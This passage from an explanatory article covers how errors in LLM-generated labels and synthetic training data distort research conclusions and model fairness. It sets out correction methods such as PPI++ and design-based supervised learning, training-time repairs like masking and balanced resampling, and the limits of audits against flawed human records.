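The researchers then measured how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks, including detecting humour and classifying political ideology, from 21 datasets, and had 18 models label the texts using at least five prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels.

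A conclusion was wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, didn't show one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction. The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

| Source of the labels | Wrong conclusions overall | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
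| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The smallest Llama model's labels were hardly better than labels drawn at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

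Researchers can't easily tell beforehand which results to trust. On one task, labels with an accuracy score of 93% still produced wrong conclusions half the time. Close agreement among human annotators didn't predict reliable conclusions either. Wrong conclusions were most common for results near the threshold of significance. On several tasks, the models' labels led to wrong conclusions more often than labels with the same accuracy score but random errors, which suggests that the models' mistakes were systematic.

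A researcher can also choose a model and prompt whose errors produce the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This is less surprising than it sounds, because there were around a hundred combinations to choose from, but a reader who sees only the published combination can't tell whether it was chosen for its result.

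These rates may not apply to current models, because the newest models tested date from 2025 and more capable models generally made fewer errors. The gains from size were shrinking, however, since going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's error rate by only 5 points. Baumann and colleagues also dropped texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than usual, and about half of their hypotheses compared artificial groups, such as texts with and without a keyword. The 31% therefore measures risk across their test set and is a poor guide to the risk in any particular study.

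### False positives and missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small number of human labels. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was around 10%. When they combined human labels with the models' much more numerous labels without a correction, it was 30% or more. Design-based supervised learning reduced false positives substantially. A related method, confidence-driven inference, concentrates human labelling on cases where the model is likely to be wrong and accounts for this in the estimate. With 100 human labels, it brought the rate down to the intended 5%.

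Compared with uncorrected mixtures, these corrections raised the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. The audit example shows why. If the lender treats its 10,000 generated labels as facts, the standard error is 0.5 points, and a difference of 1.4 points between two such groups counts as significant, whether borrowers or the model caused it. After the correction, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the groups have to differ by about 9 points for the difference to count as significant. The uncorrected labels never contained reliable evidence about smaller differences, and the lender can detect those only by auditing more cases.

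A thousand human labels alone reduced the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, lower than with any method that also used the models' labels. In theory, adding generated labels with a well-chosen weight should never make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. But this guarantee is for large samples, and the corrections have to estimate the model's errors from the same few human labels. The uncertainty in those error estimates may have outweighed what the generated labels added, especially on tasks where the generated labels were poor.

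Baumann and colleagues did find model labels useful when people could label only very few texts. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample also reduced the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. A developer who can afford 1,000 human labels should probably start with those, and add generated labels only if the audit shows that the two correlate strongly.

### Training on corrected data

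The lender's audit gives a reliable average, but a model trains on individual examples. About half of the 4,000 borrowers labelled "not repaid" did repay, but the audit doesn't show which ones.

The lender can still soften those labels by keeping "repaid" as a probability of 100% and changing "not repaid" to 50%. With 60% of borrowers labeled "repaid" and 40% "not repaid", the labels then have the correct average of 80%, and a model trained with the log loss will learn it. But if most of the repayments wrongly labeled "not repaid" were in group B, the softened labels will be too low for B and too high for A. To correct the labels by group, the lender needs enough audited cases in each group.

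*PPI++* offers a more general approach, which corrects the training loss itself:

$$L = L_{\text{audit}}^{\text{real}} + w\left(L_{\text{full}}^{\text{generated}} - L_{\text{audit}}^{\text{generated}}\right).$$

The first term is the average loss on the audited cases with their real labels. The other two are the average losses with generated labels, on the full set and on the audited cases. On average, the sum equals the loss on real labels, so the generator's mistakes no longer bias the model.

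Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic developed this method to estimate the coefficients of fairly simple models, such as logistic regression. Using it unchanged on a large neural network would be risky because the last term is subtracted. A network that can memorise the audited cases could lower the loss without limit by giving the generator's mistakes on them a probability close to zero. It would then fit those few cases and learn little about the rest.

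### Repairs made during training

Some researchers have tried to limit inherited bias without auditing labels. Li, Chen and colleagues tested three such repairs in their experiments with biographies and cultural opinions:

- They put a warning in front of each generated example, stating that the text might contain bias.
- They replaced words that reveal a person's group. A placeholder took the place of "Arabic" or a name, and "they" replaced "he" and "she".
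- They added a penalty to the training loss for differences between generated and real text. If $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of an example, the penalty is the squared distance between the averages:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi] \right\rVert^2.$$

Wyllie and colleagues tried a different repair, called STAR, on their chains of image models. For each training batch, they drew a pool of images a quarter larger than they needed (a third larger for the harder digits). They then filled an equal quota from the pool for each combination of group and class. When the pool ran out of images for one combination, they filled the gap at random from the remaining images, which usually came from the majority.

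| Repair | What the developer must know first | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Which examples are generated | Gender bias in identifying occupations and recommending salaries | Hiring, and most cultural tasks |
| Masking | Which examples are generated, and which words reveal the group | Openly stated bias, and small generated shares | Implied bias, and tasks that need the hidden words |
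| Penalty | Which examples are generated, and what comparable real text looks like | Salaries and hiring, mostly at generated shares up to 20% | Stories about different cultures, and some prompts at a share of 50% |
| Balanced resampling | Each example's group and class, and the right mix | Coloured digits and celebrity faces | FairFace |

Li, Chen and colleagues hoped that the warning would prompt the model to correct for the bias. It may also simply let the model learn separate answers for generated and real examples, as a formatting quirk could. If so, the generated records would not affect how the model scores a lender's real applications, which carry no warning, and the lender could have left those records out when training a model to score applications.

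Masking can't remove a bias in how the generator describes people. If generated biographies of women emphasize their kindness and those of men their achievements, the pattern remains even after masking changes every "she" to "they". In the tests with GPT-4o-mini, where generated text had lowered men's salaries and hiring rates, masking raised both, but a gap between men and women remained.

The penalty compares only averages. If generated text makes women sound less senior than they are and men more senior, the two errors can cancel in the overall average, and the penalty may not change. The penalty also pulls the generated text towards the real text, including any prejudice in it.

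All three repairs produced average improvements that were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p-values between 0.02 and 0.05). None worked on every task, and Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that developers also need to generate the data carefully.

Balanced resampling corrects the mix of cases but not their labels. In their experiments, Wyllie and colleagues based the quotas on class labels from the previous classifier and group labels from another. They warn that resampling may send images of a minority through the chain more often, giving the classifiers more chances to mislabel them.

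The method reduced unfairness on the two sets of coloured digits and on the celebrity faces. It didn't make the classifiers fairer on FairFace, because the first generator produced too few usable faces of people who weren't white, and resampling can't create new ones. It also had less effect when half of the training data was real, because the classifiers were already fairer.

Someone also has to choose the quotas. Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas for simplicity and say that no mix is objectively best. In the lending example, equal quotas for repaid and unpaid loans would teach the model that both groups repay 50% of their loans. The predicted repayment rates would then be equal, but a lender with a 75% cut-off would refuse everyone.

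### When no trustworthy record exists

An audit corrects the generated labels towards its own labels, even when its own are wrong. In the formula for the corrected average, the two generated terms cancel on average, which leaves the audit's mean. If the bank's records overstate repayment by 5 points, the corrected estimate will too, and neither a different weight nor a larger audit will change that.

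Some audit labels are unreliable because people make mistakes or disagree. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) handle this by applying the correction twice. Two annotators label a random sample, and an expert decides the final label for a random part of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the annotators' labels, and the corrected labels are used to correct the model's. In simulations with 50,000 cases, of which annotators labelled about a tenth, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The expert can concentrate on cases where the annotators disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because two people can make the same mistake.

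There may be no fact about whether a comment is toxic beyond what careful judges would say. Chew and Williams therefore define the truth as the label that the expert procedure would assign. An audit can then show how far a model departs from that procedure. Deciding whether the procedure captures what people mean by "toxic" requires an argument about the procedure rather than more labels.

Accurate records can also measure the wrong thing, as arrest registers and health care costs do. If the developer can't find a better measure, they can state how wrong the records might be and report a range. If at most 5 of the lender's 100 audited outcomes could be wrong, the repayment rate in the audit is between 75% and 85%, before allowing for random error. If the lender would make the same decision at either end of the range, these possible errors don't affect it.

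Wyllie and colleagues designed their resampling for cases in which past discrimination makes the recorded labels doubtful. They draw on the idea of algorithmic reparation, which uses models to redress past harm. In predictive policing, this could mean giving less weight to the records of people the police have watched too closely, or requiring stronger evidence before making a harmful prediction. Such a repair may look worse on the usual measures. On one of the digit sets, the gap between groups in error rates began to widen after 15 rounds, while the gap in how often each group received the favourable answer kept narrowing. Only the error rates depend on the old labels, so a developer who distrusts those labels needs other grounds for choosing which measure to follow. Another option under algorithmic reparation is to stop using the predictive system.
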